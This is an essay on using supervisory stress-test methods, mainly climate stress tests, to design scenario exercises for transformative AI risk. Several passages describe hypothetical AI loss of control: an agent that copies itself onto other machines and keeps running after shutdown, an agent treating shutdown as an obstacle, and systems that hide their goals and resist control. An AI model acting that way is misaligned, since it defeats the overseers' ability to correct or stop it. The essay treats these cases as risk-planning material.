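# Scenario exercises for transformative AI risk and what climate stress tests teach about them

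## Scenario exercises and the AI risks they could test

In a supervisory scenario exercise, a regulator sets out a hypothetical future and examines how the institutions it oversees would fare. Central banks developed the method mainly for recessions. Since 2018, when the Dutch central bank ran an early pilot, many of them have applied it to climate change, a risk whose probability nobody could estimate reliably. Artificial intelligence poses a similar difficulty, because regulators, firms and governments have little past experience from which to judge how they would cope if an AI system escaped human control or people used one to cause large harm. The climate exercises show what happens when regulators try to test for such a risk.

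### The ordinary bank stress test

The most familiar supervisory exercise is the stress test, which measures whether an institution stays above a set standard under a severe shock. Toronto Centre's *Supervisory Stress Testing* (2024), a primer from a body that trains financial supervisors, lists three features of the supervisory version: the authority designs and directs it, several institutions face the same shocks at the same time, and the authority uses the results in its own decisions. Banks also run their own stress tests, but each picks its own shocks, so nobody can compare the results.

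For banks the standard is usually a capital ratio. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators take its strictest form, common equity tier 1 (CET1), and divide it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one:

CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank with £14.50 of this capital for every £100 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 14.5%. If a recession costs it £3.50 more than it earns, and the risk weights don't change, the ratio drops to 11%. The supervisor then asks whether 11% is enough.

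Those are the figures for the British banking system as a whole. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) set out the recession, in which UK output falls 5%, unemployment peaks at 8.5%, house prices drop 28% and the central bank's interest rate reaches 8%. Seven banks, which together account for 75% of the banking system's lending to the UK economy, projected their losses over five years, and the Bank made its own estimates. The aggregate ratio fell from 14.5% to a low of 11.0%, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), and no bank had to strengthen its capital. Barclays came closest to its hurdle rate, the level the Bank expects it to hold. Its ratio fell to 9.3%, which was 2.1 percentage points above that rate, as Risk.net reported in *Barclays runs closest to capital hurdles in BoE stress test*. The results then inform the capital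 buffers that the Bank sets, but not mechanically, because supervisors also weigh a bank's governance and risk management.

American stress tests rely more on the supervisor's own models. In its latest test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected nearly $708 billion of losses at 32 large banks, enough to lower their combined CET1 ratio from 12.8% to 11.2%, against a regulatory minimum of 4.5%. But those models are disputed. The Federal Reserve has put them out for public comment, and in February 2026 it voted to leave the banks' stress-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it can take the comments into account.

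Regulators want a scenario that is "severe but plausible", bad enough to reveal weakness and credible enough to justify preparing for it. For a recession, they can partly quantify this. The Federal Reserve ran the first big supervisory test on the 19 largest US banks in early 2009. As the Toronto Centre recounts, officials set the harsher of two scenarios so that each economic variable had roughly a 10 to 15% chance of turning out worse than the scenario assumed. They gave the banks ranges of likely loss rates, based on large banks' past losses and on models relating loan performance to the economy, and questioned any of the banks' estimates that looked too low. Ten of the 19 banks needed a total of $75 billion in new capital, and publishing the results helped to calm the markets. The test relied on a rough probability for the shock and a record of losses from earlier ones.

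### Why climate did not fit

Climate change threatens a bank in two ways. Physical risk is the risk of damage from weather and warming, including sudden events such as floods and storms and gradual changes such as rising seas and higher average temperatures. Transition risk is the risk of losses from the move away from fossil fuels, for example when a carbon tax or a cheaper technology ruins a company that owes the bank money. There is some trade-off between the two, since doing little about emissions protects coal companies for now but leads to more flooded houses later.

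Neither transition risk nor physical risk had a usable historical record. *Stress-testing banks for climate change* (Baudino and Svoronos, 2021) compared the early Dutch, French and British exercises and described several gaps in the data. For some transition risks, no data existed because nothing like the transition had happened before. Data existed for physical risks, but past weather had become a poor guide to future weather. Banks had also never gathered some of the data they could have, because climate risk had not seemed large enough to justify the effort. The Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, argues more generally in its discussion paper *The role of climate scenario analysis in strengthening the management and supervision* (2024) that a recession is a temporary shock, after which the economy works much as before, whereas climate change alters the structure of the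 economy. Past losses provide little information about that kind of change.

The next obstacle was the long time horizon. An ordinary test models up to about three years, or five in the current British version, but Baudino and Svoronos found climate tests running to 30 or 50. Most bank loans last a few years, so a test that reaches 2050 covers loans that nobody has made yet, to borrowers who may not exist. The authority can freeze today's balance sheet for the whole period, which is convenient, but Baudino and Svoronos consider it highly unrealistic. Or it can let banks adjust over time, in which case a bank can reduce its projected losses by assuming that it will sell the bad assets in time or that some new technology will emerge.

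Politics was another source of uncertainty. The Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) described three scenarios that differed mainly in whether governments acted from 2021, acted late and abruptly from 2031, or did nothing further. In the early-action scenario, the British carbon price rises from about $30 a tonne to just under $900 by 2050. In the late-action scenario, it stays at $30 until 2030 and then rises sharply to more than $1,000. A bank that lends to steelmakers would fare very differently in each scenario, and which one occurs depends on decisions that parliaments have yet to make. The Bank of England said the scenarios were not forecasts.

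Many authorities based such futures on scenarios published by the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors that dates its founding to a Paris summit in December 2017. Membership is voluntary under the NGFS's *Charter of the Central Banks and Supervisors Network* (2026), so the network can supply a common starting point but cannot require anyone to use it or stop members from leaving. *Network of Central Banks and Supervisors for Greening the Financial System*, a guide by the law firm Thommessen, reports 152 members for August 2026 and notes that the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies left in 2025, citing changed priorities.

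Climate stress tests break with ordinary practice only in part. Baudino and Svoronos thought that the governance of a climate test, and the way an authority sets its aims, need differ little from the usual, but that the scenarios, models and data had to change. The difference in time horizons has since narrowed too, because the Basel Committee now describes short climate scenarios of three to five years, in which a sudden policy change causes the damage, as a complement to the long ones.

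### Capital, learning and rehearsal

People use "stress test" for exercises with quite different purposes, which causes a good deal of confusion. One purpose is to set banks' capital requirements. The results then cost somebody money, so the numbers have to be comparable between banks and defensible if the bank with the worst result challenges them.

Another purpose is to learn where the weaknesses are. An exploratory scenario has no pass mark and no direct effect on required capital. The Bank of England called its 2021 climate exercise a learning exercise, ruled out using it to set capital, and planned to publish results for the system rather than for individual firms. The Federal Reserve (2022) likewise described its own climate pilot as "distinct and separate from bank stress tests". An exploratory exercise can be useful even if its numbers are crude. If ten banks give wildly different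 estimates of the same loss, a capital test has failed, but an exploratory exercise has shown that banks do not know how to measure that loss.

The remaining purpose is to rehearse decisions. In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers respond to a scripted crisis as it unfolds. The exercise tests whether they notice the problem, reach the right people and choose in time, and it may not involve a loss figure. Climate exercises have done little of this, although the British one did ask firms how they would change their business in each scenario. The European Central Bank's 2024 cyber test came closer to a rehearsal. According to the Toronto Centre, the scenario began with an attack that had already succeeded, and banks had to activate emergency procedures and restore normal operations. The assessment was mostly qualitative.

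The boundary between learning exercises and capital requirements is not fixed. The Basel Committee lists capital and liquidity assessment among four possible objectives of climate scenario analysis, alongside identifying risks, managing them and testing business strategy. *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, September 2026) reports on an updated guide for central banks that also links climate risk to bank capital. A bank that expects a learning exercise to lead to capital requirements has a reason to be less candid in it. Designers of AI exercises would face the same problem with AI developers, who know the most about their systems' failures and have the most to lose from describing them to a regulator.

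### The AI risks in question

Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the economy and society, for better or worse, on the scale of the industrial revolution. Two ways it could go badly are suited to scenario exercises.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Suppose a company has an AI agent run its servers. The agent copies itself onto machines elsewhere and keeps working after the company shuts down the original, and engineers can remove the copies only by switching off services that hospitals and shops depend on. An agent that ignores an instruction, and that an operator then stops with one command, has malfunctioned, but this is not loss of control because regaining control was easy.

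Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. A criminal group might use an AI model to find flaws in the software of several hundred hospitals and lock all their records on the same night. The AI does what its users ask, so the fault lies in the request.

Whether a scenario involves misuse or loss of control affects who takes part in the exercise. Misuse involves people whom the police can look for and a government can threaten or bargain with. If an AI system is out of control, there may be no such people, and the developer's engineers become the most important participants. A scenario could also combine the two, if someone deliberately released an agent with orders to spread and then lost control of it. Scenarios don't require fully transformative AI either, since the hospital attack needs only a system that is very good at one thing.

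### Climate and AI as objects of an exercise

Set beside a recession, climate and AI look alike in some respects and very unlike in others.

| | Recession | Climate change | AI loss of control or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the shock | Rough estimate from past downturns | No agreed figure | No agreed figure |
| Record of losses | Several downturns | Partial, and a weaker guide as weather changes | Fragments, such as past cyberattacks |
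| Time the scenario covers | Two to five years | 30 to 50 years, sometimes three to five | Perhaps hours to months |
| Model of the cause | Economic models, disputed in detail | Physics linking emissions to warming | None that experts share |
| Opponent who adapts | No | No | Yes, human or machine |

Climate risk and AI risk resemble each other mostly in the first two rows. Both involve deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on the model that produces them. Both have partial precedents but no full one. Their effects also cross sectors. A drought reaches a bank through farmers, power stations and food prices, and a rogue or hostile AI system could reach it through a cloud provider, a payment network or a panic among depositors. Testing one bank at a time would miss much of this.

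Speed may be the most important difference. A bank can change what it owns over 30 years, so a climate exercise can test its strategy. If an AI crisis lasts three days, there is no time to change strategy, and the exercise has to test who is available and who has the authority to disconnect a system. The assumption that a balance sheet stays fixed, which is unrealistic over 30 years, is reasonable over three days. AI systems also change quickly, so a scenario may describe last year's systems by the time anyone plays it.

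The NGFS can publish its climate scenarios in full because publishing them does not make storms more likely. A detailed account of how an AI-assisted attack would bring down a payment system, however, might help attackers. But if the account is kept secret, outsiders cannot check its assumptions, and institutions cannot compare results as easily.

An AI system could also respond to what the defenders do. In climate scenarios, governments and markets react, but the weather does not adapt to get around flood defences. An AI agent pursuing a goal might treat an attempted shutdown as an obstacle to get around, so a path fixed in advance, like the yearly carbon prices in the British exercise, would leave out much of the difficulty. Someone has to play the AI system and guess how it would behave.

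That guess lacks a scientific model behind it, because no accepted formula turns an AI system's abilities into a likelihood or size of harm. Climate scientists can estimate, within a range, how much warming follows from a given quantity of emissions, and the economic part of a climate scenario starts from that estimate. Even with a good physical model, though, climate scenarios can omit large effects at later steps. The Bank of England left mass migration and conflict out of its scenarios, while acknowledging that they would make the economic damage worse.

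The analogy therefore needs testing one practice at a time. Climate practices that address the lack of probabilities, such as running several scenarios side by side or keeping a learning exercise separate from capital rules, are reasonable candidates for AI, but those that depend on decades of warning or a shared physical model are poor ones. Other kinds of stress test may sometimes be better models than climate tests. The European cyber test dealt with the unknown probability of an attack by assuming that the attack had succeeded, and an AI exercise could start from the same kind of assumption.

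## Choosing scenarios without probabilities

The designer of a scenario exercise has to pick a few futures from a very large number. For a recession, rough probabilities help rule out trivial and absurd scenarios. Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about how to choose scenarios without agreed probabilities, and central banks took on the same dispute when they adopted the researchers' scenarios.

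### The dispute over emissions scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Researchers had produced them with six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about population, technology and other factors. They declined to say which scenarios were more likely because they thought nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them, and they considered the full range the best description of the uncertainty.

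The climate scientist Stephen Schneider thought it was a mistake to leave out probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the case for probabilities as being that decision-makers who get none from experts will inevitably supply their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases. For example, an official choosing the height of a sea wall cannot build for 40 futures at once. She will pick the middle line on the chart, or the line that fits her budget, and so assign a probability without noticing.

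Grubler and Nakicenovic, two of the researchers behind the scenarios, replied in the same journal with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Emissions depend on what societies choose to do, and nobody can rerun the 21st century to count how often governments adopt a carbon tax, so on this view any probability assigned to a social future is only an opinion.

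Nakicenovic later helped to set out the disagreement more exactly in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004). He and his colleagues accept probabilities for some physical quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, which researchers had estimated by comparing a model with temperature records going back to 1856. They are more doubtful about probabilities for the social and economic forces behind emissions, which change over time and depend on one another. They also expect decision-makers to believe whichever experts' probabilities fit the values they already hold, whereas Schneider's side feared that officials would invent convenient numbers if experts gave none.

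The later history of RCP8.5 gives some support to Schneider's fear. RCP8.5 is a high-emissions pathway in which greenhouse gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. It had no assigned probability, and many researchers and journalists came to call it "business as usual", meaning the likely result of doing nothing more to cut emissions. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that the pathway required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They thought it was a reasonable worst case to explore but a bad default, and warned that treating the worst case as the most likely outcome could make the problem look hopeless.

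Schwalm and colleagues (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that it matched total historical emissions to within 1% and was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The disagreement over RCP8.5 was partly about time horizons. A pathway can fit the next 30 years well and still require an unlikely amount of coal in 2090, so an insurer pricing floods in 2045 and a government planning for 2100 could reasonably have judged RCP8.5 differently.

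In April 2026 the scientists who design the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling dropped that level of emissions. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, called it implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the adoption of climate policies and recent emission trends. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They give no probabilities because the methods for estimating them require choices that researchers do not widely agree on. But they come close to ranking the scenarios. Their highest has emissions "as high as plausible" and their lowest has emissions as low as plausible, and they expect people to consider both less likely than the ones in between.

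Warming could still be severe even though the new scenarios have a lower emissions ceiling. They are expected to produce about 1.5 to almost 3.5°C of warming by 2100, but the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling, notes in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. This distinction between emissions and temperature was lost in political debate. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) recount in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the US president posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He had read a worst case as a forecast. A regulator that publishes an AI catastrophe scenario should expect similar misreadings, and it would help to state prominently what the scenario is for.

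### How the NGFS spreads its scenarios

The NGFS, the central banks' climate network, chose scenarios that contrast with one another. It places them on a grid with transition risk on one axis and physical risk on the other. Transition risk depends largely on when governments act and how well they coordinate, while physical risk depends on how much warming follows.

The November 2024 edition has seven scenarios. In "Net Zero 2050", governments tighten policy at once and limit warming to about 1.5°C by the end of the century, so both risks stay fairly low. In "Delayed Transition", emissions do not fall until 2030 and governments then act abruptly, which hurts companies that had no time to adjust. In "Current Policies", governments take no further action and warming reaches about 3°C. In "Fragmented World", governments act late and unevenly, so banks suffer from both the policies and the weather.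 Economic and climate models then turn these outlines into projections of prices, output and temperatures. In 2025 the network added a set of scenarios covering about five years, in which a sudden change of policy or a run of natural disasters causes the damage.

None of these scenarios has a probability. The design is useful in practice because a bank that does badly under "Delayed Transition" and well under "Current Policies" learns which of its loans depend on the timing of policy. The bank would not learn this from a single scenario that averaged the two.

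Another drawback of the grid is that evenly spaced scenarios are not evenly spaced in likelihood, and a user may average the results or treat the middle one as the forecast. The amount of warming is a design choice too. The worst physical damage arrives after 2050, outside a 30-year exercise, so the Bank of England's 2021 exercise moved damage from later decades into the period it tested. This made the scenario much less likely as a description of the years before 2050, but it let the Bank see which insurers and mortgage lenders were exposed.

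### Measuring distance from the past

If there are enough data, a designer can put a number on plausibility. Thomas Breuer and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, used a measure of how far a scenario lies from average conditions, allowing for the way variables usually move together:

M = √(x′Σ⁻¹x)

Here x is the list of shocks, and x′ is the same list written as a row. Each shock is the gap between a variable's value in the scenario and its average. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable fluctuates and how closely each pair moves together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a single variable, M is the size of the shock in standard deviations, a measure of typical fluctuation.

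Suppose that output and house prices both fall by two standard deviations. For two shocks of equal size s whose correlation is ρ, the formula reduces to:

M = √(2s² ÷ (1 + ρ))

If the correlation is +0.5, the two usually fall together, and M is √(8 ÷ 1.5), or about 2.3. If the correlation is −0.5, one usually rises when the other falls, and M is √(8 ÷ 0.5), or 4. The shocks are the same size in both cases, but the combination is far more unusual in the second. If the variables follow a normal distribution, the chance of a combination at least as extreme is about 7% with the positive correlation and about 0.03% with the negative one.

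Breuer and colleagues used this to search for scenarios. The analyst sets a maximum value of M, and a computer searches for the combination of shocks within that limit that would cost the bank the most. The search makes it harder to choose a comfortable scenario, and the limit excludes combinations so odd that bankers would dismiss them.

The analyst has to estimate Σ from a past period that resembles the future in question. A test with ten variables needs 55 separate estimates, ten for how much each variable fluctuates and 45 for how each pair moves together. Nobody has observed an economy with a carbon price of $900 a tonne. M for such a price would be enormous, but this would only confirm that the price has never been that high. Correlations also tend to change in a crisis, when investors sell all kinds of assets at once. For an AI system that escapes control, the analyst does not even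 have a list of variables with a history to measure.

### Auditing the causes

In a causal audit, the designer writes the scenario as a chain of events and asks, for each link, what would have to be true for it to hold, whether anything like it has happened before, and who could prevent it. This does not require a long run of data.

One link in the Bank of England's late-action scenario is that governments postpone action for a decade, which has plenty of precedents. Another is that they then impose a carbon price that would make steel and flights much more expensive. An auditor would want to know what had changed voters' minds. A third link is that steelmakers cannot pass the cost on to their customers. That depends on whether foreign competitors pay a similar carbon price, which the designer can specify in the scenario.

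The case against RCP8.5 was largely an audit of this kind. Critics challenged one step in the scenario, the growth in coal use, arguing that cheaper alternatives existed. They did not calculate how far the scenario departed from the past. Van Vuuren and colleagues then addressed this objection in their own high scenario by supplying causes. In it, governments roll back climate policies and the spread of renewable energy slows substantially.

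An audit relies on the auditor's judgement. Demanding a precedent for each link in a scenario also tends to remove the surprises that an exercise should include. Lempert and colleagues recommend also asking which plausible models, values and strategies the analysts left out. For AI, the audit would have to cover links such as how a runaway agent obtained passwords and paid for computing power.

### Starting from the failure

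In a reverse stress test, participants start with a stated failure and work back to events that could cause it. They do not need to agree on a cause in advance, which helps when there are too many possible causes to list.

The largest recent example is ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), in which 110 banks each had to devise a geopolitical scenario that would lower their CET1 capital ratio by at least 300 basis points, for example from 16% to 13%. The ECB based the size of the fall on past losses. Over the past 15 to 20 years, which include the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis, the median fall in years when EU banking sectors lost capital was about 225 to 250 basis points. About a fifth of the banks chose to aim for a fall of more than 300 basis points.

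Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would rescue the economy with measures they had not already approved. Banks had to trace the damage through three transmission channels: financial markets, the real economy, and safety and security (which covers conflict and cyberattacks). They also had to say how they would respond.

The banks chose very different scenarios, with triggers that included wars, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter explicitly mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route for much of the Gulf's oil. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, a critical article on Risk.net, noted that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. The ECB answers that it asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not the most likely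 one. That is a fair defence in principle, since a bank can find its weak point without predicting the next war. Disrupted energy supply was also a common trigger, so some banks may have captured the effects of a closed strait without naming it.

The severity of the scenarios was harder to interpret. The ECB compared the banks' shocks with the historical range for each variable and found a wide spread, because some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the same amount of capital. A bank that can reach the target only with an implausibly deep recession may be very safe, or its models may barely respond to shocks and so understate its risks. The reverse test flags such a bank, but the supervisor has to investigate further to find out which explanation is right.

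Other weaknesses were clearer. Several banks projected a large loss of capital with hardly any strain on their cash, although in past crises the two have usually occurred together. The rescue plans were often too hopeful. Of the banks, 59% planned to suspend or cut dividends, 40% to sell loans or other assets, and 22% to raise new capital. Each plan looked reasonable for one bank on its own, but if dozens of banks try to sell loans in the same month, there may be few buyers at a decent price. A supervisor can see this only by collecting all the plans, which is a good reason to run such an exercise across a whole industry.

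ECB Banking Supervision will discuss the failings with each bank. Poor governance or modelling could eventually raise a bank's binding capital requirement, but the results will not change the non-binding capital guidance that the ECB gives to banks. The exercise replaced a simulation that banks would otherwise have had to submit that year, which limited the extra work for banks.

In a reverse test, somebody still has to judge whether each route to the failure is plausible. But the method makes that judgement easier to criticise, because a supervisor with 110 routes to the same loss can see which causes recur and which nobody thought of.

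### Why detail misleads

Whichever method the designer uses, the result is usually a story, and people are bad at judging how likely stories are. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the chance of the whole sequence is only 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Adding an event to a scenario can't make it more probable, but often makes the scenario feel more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the suspension happens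 in every future where both events happen. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

Granger Morgan and David Keith (2008) applied this to climate scenarios in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide*. They argued that detailed storylines make people overconfident, because a reader who has absorbed one account of how emissions rise finds it hard to think of other ways to reach the same level. Detail therefore leads people to overestimate the probability of the particular story and underestimate the probability of the outcome. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%, but someone who has studied a single route may be thinking only about the 5%.

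Exercises need detail, because a bank cannot calculate its losses from a vague scenario and a minister cannot decide how to respond to one. But designers can limit the detail to what participants need for their decisions, and can show them a few other routes to the same outcome before the exercise starts. They should also be suspicious of a scenario that everyone in the room finds compelling.

### Useful or probable

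Many practitioners would say that this dispute doesn't matter, because a scenario needs to be useful for the exercise, even if it is improbable. A school holds a fire drill without estimating the chance of a fire in the chemistry lab. If the drill reveals a locked exit, the school should unlock it, however unlikely a fire is.

This is right about cheap repairs, but it is less convincing when preparation is expensive. To decide whether to install sprinklers, the school needs to consider how likely a fire is. A government would soon run out of money if it prepared for every useful scenario, but preparing only for the scenarios in its exercises would mean treating all the others as impossible.

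Smith and Stern (2011) accept that nobody can do a standard expected-utility analysis, which means weighting each outcome by its likelihood and picking the option with the best average, without suitable probabilities. They argue that a government can still act rationally by treating climate policy as risk management. Lempert and colleagues describe how this can work. The analyst starts from the available policies, tests each against many possible futures, and looks for one that does reasonably well in most of them. The analyst then works out how likely the bad futures would have to be for a different policy to be the better choice, and people can debate whether those futures are that likely.

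Suppose a group of hospitals can pay £2 million a year to be able to work for a week without networked computers. An attack that locked its records would cost £100 million without this preparation and £40 million with it, so the preparation saves £60 million if the attack happens. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of an attack is more than 2 ÷ 60, or about 3.3%. Two experts who put the chance at 5% and 20% would therefore both support the purchase, despite their disagreement about the risk. If the same arrangements would also help in a power cut or after a botched software update, they could be worth buying even if the chance of a cyberattack were below 3.3%.

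But if one expert says 1% and the other says 10%, the threshold falls between their estimates and somebody has to decide whom to believe. No insurance premium exists for geopolitical losses. One would offer some guidance, because insurers lose money if they misjudge the odds. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market could establish what this insurance should cost, and that there is no such market.

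Designers can therefore choose scenarios without probabilities, but people who set budgets cannot avoid them entirely. Keeping scenario choice separate from budgeting seems better than attaching a percentage to each storyline. Schneider's argument is strongest when a large expense depends on the probability. In those cases, it makes sense to ask experts for a rough range and compare it with the threshold.

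### When AI forecasters disagree

AI forecasters do publish probabilities, and they disagree about more than the numbers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory.

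In the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They too call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

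This is deep uncertainty, because the two groups disagree about what it would take for a capable AI system to change the world. Averaging their views would produce a date that neither group believes. The forecasts also don't include the probability that an AI system escapes control. A scenario designer might want that probability more than the date when a system could first escape.

The group also revised its odds quickly, so an exercise that a regulator had built around the earlier ones would soon have been out of date. It is safer to build scenarios around the points the forecasters disagree on, such as how capable AI systems become and how much authority people give them, and to vary those separately.

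### The British government's five AI scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five scenarios as a shared starting point for government departments to test their policies. The scenarios vary six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share access to the best systems, how secure and controllable the systems are, how much people use them, how many workers they displace, and how far governments cooperate.

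The office first used the method in 2023, with more than 70 experts and five uncertainties. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For 2026 the office kept the approach, made job displacement an uncertainty of its own, and rewrote the scenarios using newer evidence. It also added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", for balance.

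| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Security | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Safeguards contain most harms | Losses confined to certain jobs and sectors |
| Open Frontier | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Widespread malicious use, as attack outpaces defence | Considerable displacement |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Shared international standards prevent most severe harm | Some displacement, many new jobs |
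| Transformation Economy | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Systems generally safe | Widespread displacement |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems hide their goals, resist control and run critical services | Widespread displacement |

The scenarios have no probabilities, and the office puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work. Schneider's objection applies here too. Two of the five scenarios have slowing progress, two have steady progress and one has a take-off, so a hurried reader could easily infer odds of 40, 40 and 20%. The experts chose the five for variety, so the number of scenarios of each type doesn't indicate how likely that type is.

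Some of the choices look cautious compared with the forecasts. In "Take-Off", the government's most extreme scenario, AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The AI Futures Project gives something like this roughly even odds of happening before 2028. The scenario is therefore close to the middle of one group's expectations, and a designer who wanted a severe case would have to bring the date forward.

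The scenarios do not cover the position of Kapoor and his co-authors well either. In its scenarios, the office generally assumes that more capable AI will be used more, though it concedes that laws, costs or habits could keep use low even if AI is highly capable. Only "Augmented Growth", in which people stay involved in most tasks, comes close to describing highly capable AI that is little used.

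Both this set and the new climate scenarios deliberately leave out part of the world's response, which makes them less accurate as forecasts but more useful as tests. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume that climate damage does not affect the economy that produces the emissions, so that other researchers can calculate the damage separately. The Government Office for Science assumes no new action by the UK government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

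AI scenarios also go out of date much faster than climate scenarios. In the previous round of climate modelling, about five years passed between the writing of the scenarios and the final model runs, so some of the projected years were already over. A delay that long would ruin an AI exercise. The office reports that the length of software tasks leading AI models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Its first set of scenarios dates from 2023, was published in April 2025 and had been replaced by June 2026.

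The five scenarios describe the state of the world in 2030, and an exercise needs an event within that world. The office encourages departments to write their own by asking what each future would mean for their area. A reverse stress test is a natural way to do this. A financial regulator could take "Open Frontier" as the background, state that card payments have been down nationwide for three days, and ask each bank and payment firm how an AI-assisted attack or a runaway agent could have caused the failure.

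The regulator could not base the size of that failure on past crises, as the ECB did, because there have been too few comparable events. It would instead have to start from what the public could not tolerate. Firms might also overlook some routes to the failure. In the ECB's exercise, 86 of the 110 banks named cyberattacks among the operational disruptions they might face, so firms would probably think of misuse. They might not think of an AI system acting without anyone's orders, and the regulator may have to require at least one route that begins that way.

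## Turning a storyline into losses

Before a bank can test its capital against a storyline such as "Delayed Transition", somebody has to estimate the resulting losses. That means working out how late and abrupt climate policy would affect energy prices, then steelmakers, and then the bank's loans to steelmakers. The NGFS does the early steps with a chain of computer models, in which the results of one become the inputs of the next. Banks mostly do the rest themselves.

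### The chain of models

*Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the fifth edition of the scenarios. Many of the people who wrote it work at the institutes that run the models.

| Link | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and economy models | Population, economic growth, climate policies, technology costs | Energy use, carbon prices, emissions |
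| Climate model | Emissions | Global average temperature |
| Damage function and hazard models | Temperature and other climate data | Lost output and damage from extreme weather |
| Macroeconomic model | Energy use, carbon tax revenue, climate damage | Output, prices and interest rates by country |
| Sector estimates | National results and energy results | Costs and sales by industry |
| The bank's credit models | Industry results and the bank's own loans | Defaults and losses |

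The NGFS uses three energy and economy models. Modellers give all three the same middle-of-the-road future, in which world output grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050, and add the climate policies in the storyline. The models then calculate which fuels, power stations and farmland would meet those policies at low cost. Two of the models assume that decision-makers can foresee the whole path ahead, while the third assumes they have only limited foresight.

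One of the results is a carbon price, which is the cost of cutting the last tonne of emissions needed to reach the target, not a forecast of any tax. The NGFS put this price at about $300 a tonne by 2035 for a world on course for net zero emissions in 2050.

Technology costs depend partly on judgement. Solar panels cost about $350 per kilowatt of capacity in 2050 in one model and about $1,020 in another, although the higher figure partly reflects the cost of batteries. The models divide the world into between 12 and 32 regions, which is too coarse for a bank that lends in a single country. An algorithm therefore starts each country from its actual energy use and moves it gradually towards its regional average. Final energy demand reaches that average in 2100 under "Net Zero 2050" and in 2200 under "Delayed Transition". Researchers chose these dates to suit the storylines, after experimenting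 with the method.

A climate model called MAGICC converts the emissions into a global average temperature. This step is the best grounded in physics, but it still produces a range of temperatures, and the damage estimates use the middle of that range.

Damage then enters the chain in two ways. For the gradual effects of warming, a formula called a damage function converts a physical change, such as a temperature rise, into lost economic output. Separate models partly cover droughts, extreme heat, river floods and tropical cyclones. For example, the cyclone estimates include wind damage but not rain damage, and the flood estimates hold property values at their 2005 level.

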